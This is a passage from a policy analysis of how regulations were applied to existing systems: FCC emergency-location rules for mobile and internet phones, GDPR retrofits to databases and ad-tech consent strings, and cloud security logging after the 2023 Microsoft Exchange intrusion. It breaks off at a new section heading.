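The target's timetable implicitly required a particular method. Once a call centre asked for the service, the carrier had to locate all emergency calls in that area from a fixed date. Carriers could meet this requirement by upgrading their networks, but not by relying on new handsets, because customers replace their phones gradually. The FCC had assumed in 1996 that only network methods would work, and it later conceded that the single date had "unintentionally precluded" handset methods.

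In September 1999, the FCC changed the rule to let carriers phase in location-capable handsets (*Wireless Radio Services; Compatibility With Enhanced 911 Emergency Calling Systems*, 1999). Carriers that did so had to meet a stricter accuracy standard and start selling the handsets whether or not any call centre had asked for the data.

| Route | For 67% of calls | For 95% of calls |
|---|---:|---:|
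| Measuring from the network | 100 metres | 300 metres |
| Positioning in the handset | 50 metres | 150 metres |

Some carriers complained that having two standards was not neutral. The FCC answered that a rule can look neutral and still favour one technology, as its own 1996 rule had, and that cost, reliability and speed of deployment mattered as well as accuracy. This seems fair, though correcting the rule took three of the five years that carriers had been given.

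### Deadlines, waivers and fines

The handset makers Nokia, Motorola and Ericsson then asked for much more time. They did not plan to develop GPS handsets until carriers placed firm orders, and they expected to need about 18 months after that. The FCC had no rule that bound manufacturers, so it could put pressure on them only through the carriers. In 2000 it moved some deadlines but refused most of what the manufacturers wanted.

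| Step | 1999 rule | Makers' proposal | 2000 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable handsets on sale | March 2001 | April 2002 | October 2001 |
| 50% of new handsets | October 2001 | April 2004 | June 2002 |
| All or nearly all new digital handsets | October 2002 (95%) | April 2005 (100%) | December 2002 (100%) |
| Handsets in use | "Reasonable efforts" to reach 100%, December 2004 at the earliest | No date named | 95% by 31 December 2005 |

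The FCC argued that a long delay would be unfair to companies that had worked to meet the original dates. It also expected prices to fall quickly only once handsets sold in volume, so a delay might not make them cheaper.

The FCC loosened the schedule anyway by granting waivers. In 2000 it allowed VoiceStream, whose network used a technology few American carriers had adopted, to start by locating 67% of calls to within 1,000 metres while the company introduced handsets with better positioning. In 2001 the FCC granted relief to Nextel, Sprint, Verizon, AT&T Wireless and Cingular. Nextel, for example, got until December 2004 to make every new handset location-capable, because Motorola was its only supplier and had not finished the product. The FCC still held Nextel to the final target of 95% by the end of 2005.

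Meeting that target would have required very fast turnover. By the replacement formula, owners would have had to replace about 63% of phones a year to reach 95% within three years of the date when every new phone had to comply. This estimate ignores growth in the number of phones and any compliant phones already in use by that date.

Sprint Nextel, formed by a merger in 2005, had reached 81.3% by the deadline. The FCC's *Request for Waiver of Location-Capable Handset Penetration Deadline by Sprint Nextel Corporation* (2007) sets out the company's reasons. In July 2004 a software fault disabled GPS in about 4.7 million Nextel phones, which cut Nextel's share of working location-capable handsets to zero. The company posted free repair kits to 2.14 million customers, but most of the affected phones were still unrepaired in October 2005. It also offered certain large customers free replacements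 for 37,000 phones, but they asked for only 3,095. By its own account, it would have reached only 88% even without the fault. It blamed the rest of the gap on handsets that arrived late and on loyal customers who changed phones less often than the FCC had assumed.

The FCC refused Sprint Nextel's request for two more years because it found that the company had done too little before the deadline. It also refused requests from Alltel and U.S. Cellular. In August 2007, it proposed fining Alltel $1 million (FCC, 2008). According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fines proposed for 3 wireless carriers* (2007), it also planned to fine Sprint Nextel $1.3 million and U.S. Cellular $500,000, and the companies had 30 days to object. Sprint Nextel's fine came to less than 40 cents for each of the 3.5 million customers who still had a defective phone in mid-2005. A fine that small seems unlikely to have driven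 the company's decisions, although carriers also had reason to keep the goodwill of the agency that licensed their spectrum. RCR Wireless' *FCC fines Sprint Nextel, Alltel, U.S. Cellular over E911* reported that by then Sprint Nextel estimated, based on a January 2007 study, that roughly 94.7% of its customers had phones that could be located. The last few percentage points had taken about a year longer than the rule allowed.

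### 120 days for internet telephone companies

Internet telephone services created the same problem. Customers could plug in their phones anywhere with broadband and choose an area code from another part of the country. The equipment that routes emergency calls could not recognise these area codes. Some companies sent the calls to administrative lines whose staff did not handle emergencies, and people in danger did not get help.

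The FCC had held back from regulating the young internet phone industry for fear of hindering it. Its *E911 Requirements for IP-Enabled Services* (2005) then gave companies 120 days, until 28 November 2005, to send every emergency call to the right local centre with a call-back number and the caller's registered address. Customers had to update that address themselves when they moved. The FCC did not require the caller's actual position, because no company could yet detect it reliably.

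Five companies sued, arguing that the deadline was not feasible. In *Nuvio Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission*, Circuit Judge Griffith (2006) rejected the challenge for the court. A contractor, Intrado, was already offering a suitable service when the FCC issued the order, and Vonage, the largest internet telephone company, had agreed to use it across Verizon's territory before the deadline. The FCC had also noted that companies could reuse network components developed for locating mobile callers, so the slow work of the previous decade made this rule easier to meet. The agency was requiring companies to buy and connect something that already existed, and its lawyer told a judge that the deadline would not stand if nobody could meet it.

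Even so, many companies missed the date. Mark (2005), in *Vonage Markets on Despite FCC E911 Order*, reported that Vonage had the required service for only 26% of its customers. An association of emergency-call professionals had predicted that companies could achieve "the bulk of national access" in 120 days and the rest in another four to six months. In February 2006, almost seven months after the order took effect, Vonage said 57% of its customers had the service, according to Wirefly's *Vonage now provides enhanced 911 service to a majority of its customers* (2006).

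The FCC had softened the consequences three weeks before the deadline. *Enforcement Bureau Outlines Requirements of November 28, 2005 Interconnected Voice Over Internet* (2005) said that companies need not disconnect existing customers but should stop marketing and accepting new ones wherever they did not comply. This narrow form of grandfathering was sensible because disconnection would have left some people with no telephone at all. Vonage kept signing up new customers anyway. Late in 2006 the FCC had still taken no enforcement action over incomplete coverage, according to TMCnet's *Regulation Watch Year in Review*.

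### Why the mobile rule worked as far as it did

Location-capable phones probably spread mainly because people replaced their phones quickly. Customers bought new phones every few years for their own reasons, and the number of subscribers was growing fast, so carriers could change most of the phones in use by changing what they sold. The telephone switches covered by CALEA stayed in place much longer. Sprint Nextel's experience supports this explanation, because its share of location-capable phones rose through ordinary sales, while few customers accepted free repairs or replacements.

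The FCC's decision not to prescribe a location method also helped, but only after it had fixed its timetable. Network and handset companies then competed, and the FCC estimated in 1999 that as many as 20 small firms were developing location technology. By 2011, according to RCR Wireless' *FCC to sunset network-based accuracy rules for 911 service*, the FCC had decided to phase out the separate network standard and hold new networks to the stricter handset standard. If it had required network measurement in 1996, carriers would have spent heavily on the approach it later chose to phase out.

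Public demand made the rule popular but did not make people comply with it, so it is only a partial explanation. In a survey that the FCC cited in 1996, 62% of mobile users gave safety as their main reason for buying a phone. But wanting a phone for emergencies is different from wanting to replace a working phone with one that reports its position, and Sprint Nextel's customers mostly declined to do that.

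Cost recovery could easily have stalled the programme. Under the original rule, carriers did not have to provide location until a mechanism existed to pay for it, which gave them a reason to wait similar to the one CALEA gave owners of old switches. To speed up deployment, the FCC's *Second Memorandum Opinion and Order* (1999) removed that condition for carriers' costs. Call centres, however, still needed money for equipment to receive the data. Sprint Nextel argued in 2005 that most of them had not installed it, so many of the new handsets would not make their owners safer. The company had an interest in saying so, but the point was valid, because dispatchers could not use location data that their call centres could not receive.

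It is harder to tell how much the deadline itself achieved. The manufacturers' proposal would have made every new handset location-capable in 2005, more than two years after the date the FCC chose, which suggests that the rule brought the change forward. But that proposal was a response to the rule, and location companies were already planning to sell positioning for commercial uses. GPS might have reached most phones without an FCC order, though nobody can now establish when.

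### Callers indoors

The FCC's original proposal included the caller's height above ground. The agency dropped this in 1996 because height was harder to measure and, in its view, unlikely to help much outside the downtown areas of major cities. Without a height, rescuers may know which apartment block a caller is in but have to search every floor.

The testing rules also favoured outdoor calls. Handset makers and carriers had warned that location systems struggled inside buildings and between tall ones. The FCC responded in 2000 that the standard already excluded the worst 5% of calls, and that carriers need not test places where calls could not connect, which would probably include many high-rises, garages and tunnels. This made the target achievable but let carriers comply without solving the hardest cases. The FCC rules in force in 2021 still called for tests of this standard "based on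 outdoor measurements only".

Carriers had also averaged accuracy over whole states or regions, so good results in one place could hide areas where the data was "almost worthless to first responders", according to Urgent Communications' *FCC sets E911 deadlines*. In 2010 the FCC required carriers to meet the standard within each county or call centre's area, and gave them several years to do so. The FCC (2011) also listed a looser outer limit, covering 90% of calls instead of the earlier 95%.

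Meanwhile people were giving up their fixed lines, and mobile phones accounted for 69% of emergency calls by 2011. More of those calls came from indoors, where looking up a fixed line's address had worked well. The FCC's *Fourth Report and Order*, adopted in 2015, finally set targets that covered indoor calls. Carriers had to supply either an address where a dispatcher could send help or a position accurate to within 50 metres. They had to do this for 40% of all mobile emergency calls within two years and 50% within three.

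## Data systems built before the GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applied to existing records as well as new ones, even if nobody had noted why a company had collected them or when it should delete them. When companies buy a new database, they usually copy the old records into it, and whatever information those records lacked is still missing. Mobile carriers, by contrast, could improve emergency location by selling new phones, because customers soon stopped using the old ones.

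### What the law asks of stored data

The EU adopted the GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), in April 2016 and began applying it on 25 May 2018. It covers any information about an identifiable person, so a search term can count as well as a passport number. Four of its requirements bear directly on how companies store data:

- A company may collect personal data only for specified, explicit purposes, and may not later use the data in a way that conflicts with them.
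- It may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as those purposes require.
- It must erase a person's data on request "without undue delay" if one of six grounds applies and none of five exemptions does.
- It must keep records of its processing and be able to demonstrate that it complies.

Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

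The GDPR gave existing systems the same two years to prepare as new ones. *Directive (EU) 2016/680 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), a law of the same date on data held by police and prosecutors, allowed some existing systems more time. It requires automated systems to log each time someone collects, alters, consults, discloses, combines or erases data. If adding these logs to a system set up before 6 May 2016 would take disproportionate effort, a member state could allow until 6 May 2023. EU lawmakers evidently knew that adding logs to an existing system could take years.

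### Why older databases lacked these functions

Before the GDPR, engineers designed databases to be fast, cheap and reliable, and treated the data as a resource that any program could reuse. A company holding a customer's phone number could use it for login security, deliveries and marketing. Storing a list of permitted purposes with the number would have taken space, and checking the list would have slowed every request.

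Designers of data systems built before the GDPR gave deletion little attention. Sun, Guggenberger and Shastri (2026) call it a second-class operation in *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten*. A system copies each item to temporary stores, backups and other machines so that it can answer quickly and survive crashes. In Elasticsearch, a widely used search engine, the delete command only marks an item as deleted, and the software erases it later, depending on its workload. Backups keep the item indefinitely. Elasticsearch has no command for removing one item from a backup, so an operator has to restore the whole backup, delete the item and save a new copy.

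Sun and colleagues automated a thorough deletion with existing technology and about 450 lines of code. The deletion took about 24 minutes on a collection of 36 million documents, and searches ran at roughly half speed for several seconds. The collection was only 33 gigabytes and ran on one server, so a large company would need much longer.

Redis, a database that holds its data in memory for speed, had a different weakness. Developers could give an entry an expiry time, but Redis looked for expired entries by sampling. Ten times a second, it checked 20 random entries that had expiry times and deleted any that had expired. It took another sample immediately only if it had found at least five. As expired entries became scarcer, each sample was less likely to include one.

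In *Analyzing the Impact of GDPR on Storage Systems*, Shah, Banakar and colleagues (2019) loaded 128,000 entries into Redis and set a fifth of them to expire after five minutes. Redis took nearly three hours to clear the expired entries. Deleting data this slowly is reasonable when an expired entry only wastes memory, but it is a poor design when a law limits how long data may be stored. After the researchers changed Redis to check every entry that had an expiry time, it cleared expired data in under a second, even with a million entries.

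### Retrofitting three databases

The same research group then tested the law's effect on databases more broadly. Shastri, Banakar and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Benchmarking the Impact of GDPR on Database Systems*, went through the GDPR's 99 articles and found 31 that govern data storage. From these they derived seven properties that a system should record for each item of personal data:

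1. the purposes for which the company may use it;
2. the time at which it expires;
3. any uses to which the person has objected;
4. an audit trail of who has used it;
5. where it came from and who has received it;
6. whether the company has used it in automated decisions;
7. the person it concerns.

The researchers modified Redis, PostgreSQL (an open-source database) and a commercial product, which they did not name because its licence barred them from publishing the results. They followed the developers' published advice and changed as little as possible. The work took about two person-months. They then ran a standard set of ordinary reads, updates and insertions, with two million operations in each test.

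| Database | Changes needed | Speed lost to encryption and expiry checks | Speed lost to logging | Overall slowdown |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Redis | About 120 lines of code | About 10% and 20% | About 70% | 5 times |
| PostgreSQL | About 30 lines of script | 10–20% | 30–40% | 2 times |
| Commercial product | Mostly settings | 10–20% | 30–50% | 2–3 times |

Logging added the most overhead because reads, which previously left no trace, now also require a write. Each time the database fetches an item, it must record who read it and when. If a thief copies part of the database, the company has to work out whose records the thief saw, and this log makes that easier.

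Redis slowed down the most because it normally answers from memory without waiting for a disk. If the losses multiply, encryption and expiry checks alone would leave it at 0.9 × 0.8, or 72% of its original speed. Logging would multiply that by 0.3, giving about 22%, close to the measured fivefold slowdown.

Logging also slows a database more when each entry must reach the disk sooner. In their earlier test, Shah and colleagues found that Redis ran at about 5% of its original speed when it had to save each log entry before continuing. It ran at about 30% when it saved entries once a second, but a crash could then lose the last second of the log.

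Some requests that the GDPR made more common were also slow. Redis had to search the entire database to find everything about one person, so the search time grew in proportion to the data stored. PostgreSQL could use indexes, which are lists that point to matching records, but adding just two cut its ordinary speed to a third.

These results describe a severe case. Shastri and colleagues chose a strict reading of the law, under which a system should start erasing data within seconds of a request, while Google told its cloud customers that full deletion could take up to 180 days. They also did not try to optimise the modified databases. Google and Facebook helped fund the work and could have benefited from evidence that compliance was expensive, but the researchers disclosed the funding and published their software for others to check.

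The GDPR also does not require every company to keep an audit trail of every read for all its data, which is the largest cost. Its article on records of processing requires a register of matters such as purposes, types of recipient and, where possible, deletion deadlines, which a small company could keep in a spreadsheet. Unlike the police directive, this article does not expressly require a log of each consultation, though such a log may still be a sensible way to meet the GDPR's duties on security and data breaches.

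More recent work suggests that better engineering can avoid much of the slowdown. *Policy-Compliant Cloud Storage Systems* (Stavrakakis, Misono and colleagues, 2026) describes a checking layer placed in front of the databases Redis and RocksDB without altering either. With one client and logging turned off, the combined system ran at about 61% of the original speed. Most of the loss came from a protected virtual machine that stops the cloud operator from reading or altering the data. The GDPR checks reduced speed by about a further 9%.

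In a separate test, logging every operation slowed the system by less than 2%, because the layer saved entries in batches while other work continued. This suggests that much of the 2020 slowdown came from the method of logging rather than from the law, although the result is not directly comparable with the 70% loss in Redis because the layer had already slowed the database.

### When a phone number holds the database together

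Erasing personal data was especially hard for companies that had built their records around it. A database needs a key, a value that identifies each record and lets other tables refer to it. Many designers chose a phone number or email address because it was already unique. Erasing that value then breaks the links between a customer's records. An arbitrary customer number avoids the problem, but switching to one means changing every table and program that uses the old key.

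The Danish taxi company Taxa 4x35 deleted customers' names after two years but kept their phone numbers for five, because the number was the key to its database. Inspectors found 8,873,333 records of trips more than two years old that the company could still trace to customers. In March 2019 the Danish regulator proposed a fine of DKK 1.2 million. The regulator did not accept a burdensome computer system as a reason to keep data three years too long, according to *The Danish Data Protection Agency proposes a DKK 1,2 million fine* (2019), published by the European Data Protection Board.

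The furniture company IDdesign had replaced an old customer system in some shops but still used it in others. The EDPB's *Danish DPA set to fine furniture company* (2019) reports that the Danish regulator proposed a fine because the company had failed to delete data about 385,000 customers. The EDPB's *Danish SA* describes a larger case, in which Danske Bank could not document deletion rules or manual deletions for more than 400 systems. The regulator proposed a fine of DKK 10 million in April 2022, nearly four years after the GDPR took effect. Danske Bank replied that it had made good progress, but that adding time limits to certain systems was complex and slow.

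Old databases account for few of the known failures to erase data. Sun and colleagues examined 205 enforcement decisions on the right to erasure from the GDPR's first five years. Only three concerned database designs that blocked deletion, and in all three regulators told the company to redesign its system. Another 15 involved poor tools for deletion. More than half involved companies that never replied, replied late or misread the GDPR's exemptions. These figures probably understate the technical failures, because people notice when a company doesn't answer their request but cannot see a copy left in a backup.

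### Facebook's engineers and the "X data" problem

To erase a person's data, a company has to find it, but to limit what the data is used for, the company must also control what happens each time a program copies it. In 2021 privacy engineers in Facebook's advertising division described this problem in an internal document for the company's leadership. They wrote that they did not have enough control over how their systems used data to make promises such as "we will not use X data for Y purpose", and that regulators expected them to make such promises.

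Facebook engineers compared user data to ink poured into a lake, in a document that Vice obtained and reported on in 2022. The company had built open systems in which many teams could reuse data, and the engineers asked how anyone could get the ink back into the bottle. Facebook had earlier taken phone numbers that people supplied for account security and used them to suggest friends and target advertising. To follow a rule against such reuse, the company must keep a record of why it has each number, even after other programs have copied it.

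A Facebook spokesperson said that the document did not show non-compliance, because it left out the company's extensive processes and controls. Other representatives told Vice that when users opted out of having their data used in advertising, the data carried a flag from system to system. They also acknowledged that Facebook did not have technical control over every piece of data and still relied partly on people to check where data could go.

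The engineers were asking for investment, so they had a reason to make the problem sound urgent, and they did not say that every use of data broke the law. But the company representatives' own description supports the engineers' main point that the controls were incomplete. *Leak Reveals Facebook Data Management At Odds with GDPR* (Carroll, 2022), written by a privacy advocate, quotes the engineers' estimate that a system to filter out users who had opted out would take "multiple years" to build.

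A former employee told Vice that the expense could give Facebook legal cover, because the company could plausibly claim not to know what data it had. The Danish regulator had rejected a similar excuse from Taxa, although changing one taxi company's database key is far easier than tracing data through Facebook's systems.

### How Policy Zones follow data

Meta's older data controls mostly governed who could open a particular dataset. Once an authorised program had copied part of a dataset elsewhere, the restriction did not automatically follow, so staff had to audit the copies or store data for different purposes separately. Meta has since described a system called Policy Zones that attaches rules to data and checks them as programs run.

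Meta explained the newer method in July 2025 with an example from its messaging apps. The company collects details such as when a message was delivered, and engineers label these records as messaging data. A central list specifies the purposes programs may use the records for. Suppose an analyst writes a program that reads the records and produces a table of how many messages each user sent that day. Before the program runs, Policy Zones identifies which tables the program will read and write. It then checks that the program's purpose is allowed and that the new table also has the messaging label. If either check fails, Policy Zones can block the program.

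The label also passes to an AI model trained on the records, such as a spam filter. A table may inherit a restriction even when nothing sensitive remains in it. Engineers can then remove the label, but only under separate rules that may require an expert's review.

Engineers cannot start enforcing Policy Zones immediately in a system already in use, because blocking a forbidden data flow may break a product. They first label the original data and trace where it goes. They then run Policy Zones in a trial mode that reports violations without blocking them. Before they turn on enforcement, they relabel the permitted copies and cut off the forbidden ones.

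By Meta's figures, the version of Policy Zones for its data warehouse controls access to millions of datasets and checks tens of millions of data flows a day. Before Meta could trace these flows, it had to list its data, describe the structure and label the contents, which it wrote in January 2025 had taken multiple years. In 2024 Meta had said that connecting Policy Zones to its many systems also "took us years", and that a complex requirement could involve hundreds or thousands of engineers.

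Several of Meta's early designs failed. The first labels combined many rules and conflicted when data from different sources mixed, so Meta separated the labels from the rules. Checks used too much computing power until engineers made them ten times more efficient. Meta also asked each team to report its own data flows, but progress was slow, so Meta eventually built the reporting into shared software the teams already used.

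In the conference talk *Purpose Limitation with Policy Zones*, Meta engineer Marsala (2025) lists three approaches that the company adopted and later had to redesign. One passed rules automatically from service to service, another used a single policy for every requirement, and the last ran all checks when programs accessed stored data. At first, all three looked sound and let Meta build faster.

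These accounts come from Meta itself. Its openness about failures makes them more credible, but it does not say what share of its data Policy Zones covers, what the project cost or how often forbidden uses still get through. In July 2025 Meta still had to keep some data separate because Policy Zones could not follow certain programs. The accounts are good evidence that a very large company can add purpose limits to much of its existing infrastructure, and that the two years between the GDPR's adoption and its application were not enough for Meta to do so, but they cannot establish that Meta now complies with the law.

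### Adding consent to advertising auctions

Meta could change its own software, but online advertising depends on messages between many companies. When someone opens a web page, an automated auction often determines the advertisement before the page finishes loading. The website's software sends possible buyers a bid request, a message that can include the page address, the visitor's approximate location and a device identifier. Many companies use a common format called OpenRTB for these messages.

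OpenRTB originally had no field for a visitor's consent under the GDPR, so a company receiving a bid request could not tell from it whether the visitor had agreed to the use of their data. In April 2018, a month before the GDPR applied, the trade association IAB Europe launched the Transparency and Consent Framework to supply this information. According to Harbottle & Lewis' *Joint Controllers, TC Strings, and OpenRTB*, the framework was meant to help websites and apps that used OpenRTB comply with the GDPR.

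When a visitor makes choices in a consent banner, software encodes them as a short string of characters that records which purposes and companies the visitor has accepted. The string travels with the bid request. The industry could add it quickly because OpenRTB already allowed extra fields, which older software could ignore. However, the string only records permission, so a company that ignores it can still read the rest of the bid request.

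In February 2022 the Belgian data protection regulator decided that the string was itself personal data, that IAB Europe shared responsibility for it, and that the framework had no valid legal basis for processing it. The regulator fined IAB Europe €250,000. IAB Europe appealed to the Market Court in Brussels, which referred questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

In March 2024 the EU court held that the string can be personal data, and that an industry body such as IAB Europe can be jointly responsible for it, as the Belgian Data Protection Authority had argued. The string lists a visitor's preferences without naming the visitor, but a company can link it to other information about them. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) explains that it was enough that IAB Europe could ask its members for the linked data, even if it could not identify people directly.

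The Market Court gave its final judgment on 14 May 2025. It annulled the regulator's original decision for procedural faults, replaced it with its own decision and imposed the same fine, according to Freshfields' *Brussels Market Court clarifies GDPR roles in AdTech* (2025). Hogan Lovells notes that the court held IAB Europe jointly responsible for the consent string, but not for processing that takes place entirely under OpenRTB.

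Both sides found support in the judgment. IAB Europe emphasised that the court had upheld only part of the regulator's case and had not held IAB Europe responsible for what its members did with data for their own purposes. MediaPost's *IAB Europe Data Consent Framework Ruled Illegal By Belgian Court* (2025) quoted Johnny Ryan of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who said the consent system deceived hundreds of millions of Europeans. The headline overstates the judgment, which concerned version 2.0 of the framework and did not prohibit advertising auctions. But IAB Europe played down its loss, since the court confirmed violations in the system the industry had built to comply with the law.

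The judgment affected the string more directly than the auctions it had been added to. Every company that uses personal data in an auction has its own duties under the GDPR, but regulators may have to pursue those companies separately. IAB Europe wrote the rules for the string, so regulators could regulate it through that one organisation.

### How far the law bent

The GDPR's main duties applied equally to old and new systems, and companies had to pay for the changes themselves. American carriers could keep old telephone switches exempt from CALEA until the government paid, but Taxa could not keep phone numbers just because its database depended on them. Companies under the GDPR therefore had a stronger legal reason to change their systems than the carriers did, and many databases and advertising systems did gain new functions.

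The law still left room for existing systems. "Without undue delay" can mean different things for a single database and for a cloud service with many backups. When a company must erase data it has made public, the GDPR requires it to take reasonable steps to tell others who use the data, taking account of "available technology and the cost of implementation". Like the words "reasonably available" in CALEA, this lets a system's design affect how much its owner has to do. Slow enforcement also gave companies more time to comply than the law allowed.

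Some companies changed their business in Europe to avoid retrofitting their databases. Shastri and colleagues report that Instapaper, Klout and Unroll.me stopped serving Europe to avoid the trouble of complying. *USA Today* removed advertising from its European site, and *The New York Times* stopped showing personalised advertisements there. As a result, readers lost some services and publishers gave up a source of income.

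Data systems and the law both adapted, though the systems changed more than the text of the law. Adapting was hardest for companies that had not recorded the necessary information when they first collected the data. Clearview AI gathered billions of photographs from the internet for its facial recognition service without tagging them by person. When Europeans asked it to erase their pictures, it could not find the pictures by name, so it asked for another photograph to match against its database. Sun and colleagues report that several regulators treated this as an obstacle to people's rights and, for this and other violations, imposed penalties of more than €40 million.

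## Cloud security logs and switching between cloud providers

Organisations that rent servers, storage or software from a cloud provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google often depend on the provider's records when they investigate a break-in. The provider decides which events its systems record, and for years Microsoft charged extra for its more detailed security logs. Cloud providers also charged customers to move data out and built services that no competitor offered in the same form. American officials pressed for wider logging, and the EU passed a law on switching between providers.

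### The log that exposed an intrusion

In May 2023 a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, and investigators link to the Chinese state, began reading email on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. The group had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 and used it to forge tokens, which show the email service that a user has already logged in. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let the hackers use it to open government and business mailboxes too. The *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, lists 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts among the victims. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

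The State Department noticed the intrusion, which Microsoft had missed. The department paid for Microsoft's G5 licence, which included MailItemsAccessed, a log of mailbox access. Its analysts had used this log to build an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that compared the programs opening mailboxes with those that normally did. On 16 June 2023 the alert went off several times. It had given false alarms before, and the activity could have been normal, but the analysts investigated and contacted Microsoft that day.

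Organisations that bought the log would also have needed to be able to analyse it. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organisations analysed MailItemsAccessed in detail, because it produces so many entries, and that smaller organisations would struggle to do so. The State Department's analysts had three years' experience of suspicious mailbox access when they designed the alert.

The Commerce Department had no G5 licence and learned of its breach from Microsoft on 23 June. Microsoft then switched on the detailed log, but it could not supply earlier entries because it had never collected them for Commerce. The British victims also lacked the log, so investigators in Britain struggled to verify what Microsoft told them about earlier activity.

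Commerce did get some information from Microsoft, which shared extracts from its own records and internet addresses that Commerce could search for on its network. But this information was incomplete. Microsoft initially reported that the hackers had entered Commerce's mailboxes on 21 June, and later logs showed that they had entered on 6 June.

Microsoft's own logs were also incomplete. Microsoft dated the start of the intrusion to 15 May, but it normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days, and the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that the hackers may have started earlier. It had no logs showing how the hackers got the key. It drew up 46 hypotheses but had confirmed none nine months after the discovery.

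The panel concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It mostly blamed the company's handling of keys, since better logs would have exposed the hackers sooner but would not have kept them out. It also said providers should stop selling security logs as a paid extra. Every access to a customer's business data, including by the provider's own staff, should produce a log entry that the customer can see free of charge for at least six months. The panel wanted providers to keep access logs for each signing key while it was in use and for at least two years after it expired.

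### What Microsoft made free

On 19 July 2023, eight days after disclosing the intrusion, Microsoft announced in *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility* (2023) that standard-plan customers would get the email-access log and more than 30 other types of log data at no extra cost. It also raised their default retention period from 90 to 180 days. The intrusion was probably not the only reason, because Jen Easterly, who then led the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), said in the announcement that her agency had been working with Microsoft on this for over a year.

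Microsoft's systems could already produce these logs, but it released them to customers in stages. Federal agencies got them in February 2024, regardless of licence, after a six-month pilot that CISA ran with Microsoft and two White House offices. Microsoft said in a notice that it planned to finish releasing them to other standard customers in mid-September 2024, fourteen months after the announcement. Two logs that record what a user searches for in email and shared files stayed off until the customer enabled them, although Microsoft called them critical for tracing an intruder's behaviour.

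Microsoft still gave premium customers longer log storage, with a default of one year and an option to extend it to ten, and faster automated access to the data. A standard customer that discovers an intrusion seven months after it began may therefore still find that the first log entries are gone, unless it has copied them elsewhere.

State's purchase also protected others, because its report led Microsoft to the other 21 victims, few if any of which had bought the log. As in Pierson's argument about markets, a customer deciding whether to pay for a better licence has no reason to consider the value of its alerts to other organisations.

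### The 2021 order to federal agencies

The US government had already told its agencies to keep such logs. *Improving the Federal Government's Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents* (Shalanda Young, 2021), an Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memorandum known as M-21-31, set four levels of logging and a deadline for each of the upper three. It followed the SolarWinds incident, in which hackers got into agencies through widely used network-management software. Agencies had to keep most logs for 12 months in storage they could search immediately, and for another 18 months in cheaper "cold" storage. They had to keep full copies of network traffic for only 72 hours, because these take up far more space.

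Two years later, the Government Accountability Office's *Cybersecurity* (2023) found that 20 of the 23 civilian agencies it reviewed had missed the final deadline.

| Level | What the agency must log | Deadline | Agencies at this level, August 2023 |
|---|---|---|---:|
| 0, not effective | Some of the most critical logs are missing | – | 17 |
| 1, basic | All the most critical logs | August 2022 | 3 |
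| 2, intermediate | Also logs of intermediate importance | February 2023 | 0 |
| 3, advanced | Logs at every level of importance | August 2023 | 3 |

The count makes agencies look worse than they were, because an agency reached a level only when it and all its components met every requirement. One bureau missing one critical log could keep a whole department at level 0. The State Department was among the agencies that missed the final deadline, although two months earlier its analysts had caught an intrusion that Microsoft had missed. They caught it by studying one log closely, which the levels didn't reflect because they measured how much an agency collected.

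For Microsoft's cloud, even the basic level required audit logs with "Advanced Audit Features", and Advanced Audit was then the name of Microsoft's paid service. The order thus required a product that agencies' existing licences might not include. Commerce still had no G5 licence in June 2023, ten months after the deadline for the basic level. CISA said the free logs would help more agencies comply with M-21-31, so Microsoft's decision to provide them removed an obstacle that its pricing had created.

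The premium log comes closer than most cases to the avoidable mistake that Liebowitz and Margolis doubted anyone had documented. The log existed, OMB had asked for it in 2021, CISA was pressing for wider access, and Microsoft eventually provided it for free. But neither of Microsoft's 2023 announcements gives the cost of recording and storing the extra entries for every customer, so nobody outside the company can compare that cost with the harm that earlier access would have prevented.

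Free logs solved only part of the agencies' problem. Agencies told GAO that they lacked staff, had technical difficulties with logging and did not receive enough information about threats. GAO also noted that an agency might have to buy more storage to log more. In May 2026, all 19 of GAO's recommendations that individual agencies complete the logging work were still open because the agencies had not supplied enough evidence that they had done it.

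### Why the order did not last

OMB withdrew its logging order, M-21-31, on 22 May 2026. In *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*, OMB director Vought (2026) wrote that the order had improved agencies' basic capabilities, but that keeping vast quantities of data without a clear use had proved "neither operationally feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies". Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) adds that the data had become expensive to keep and that agencies needed new tools to make sense of it.

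The new minimum is to keep each log entry searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. An agency that writes one terabyte of logs a day would have stored about 913 terabytes under the old retention periods, 365 of them searchable. It would now store 365 terabytes, about half of them searchable. That saves 60% of the storage, but an investigator who learns of an intrusion 18 months later may find no logs from the time it happened.

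Calling the old order infeasible conflates technical limits with cost and time. The order was technically possible, since three agencies complied. GovExec (2023) named them as the Small Business Administration, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Agriculture, a large department with many bureaus. For the other agencies, the order may well have been too costly, too slow to carry out, or both. But the memorandum contains no cost figures, so it is impossible to tell whether OMB could have achieved most of the benefit by cutting only retention.

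Vought fixed one weakness of the old system by having agencies report what share of their systems has reached each of the new levels. But the highest level with a deadline requires only three months of searchable logs, half the baseline the memorandum sets elsewhere.

The deadlines also depended on technical guidance that CISA had not yet written. An analyst quoted by CyberScoop questioned withdrawing the old order before the new one was fully in place. CISA released the guidance in August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*. Agencies have 120 days from its release to reach the first level and 320 to reach the third, so the last deadline falls in June or July 2027, almost six years after the original order.

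### Why leaving a provider is hard

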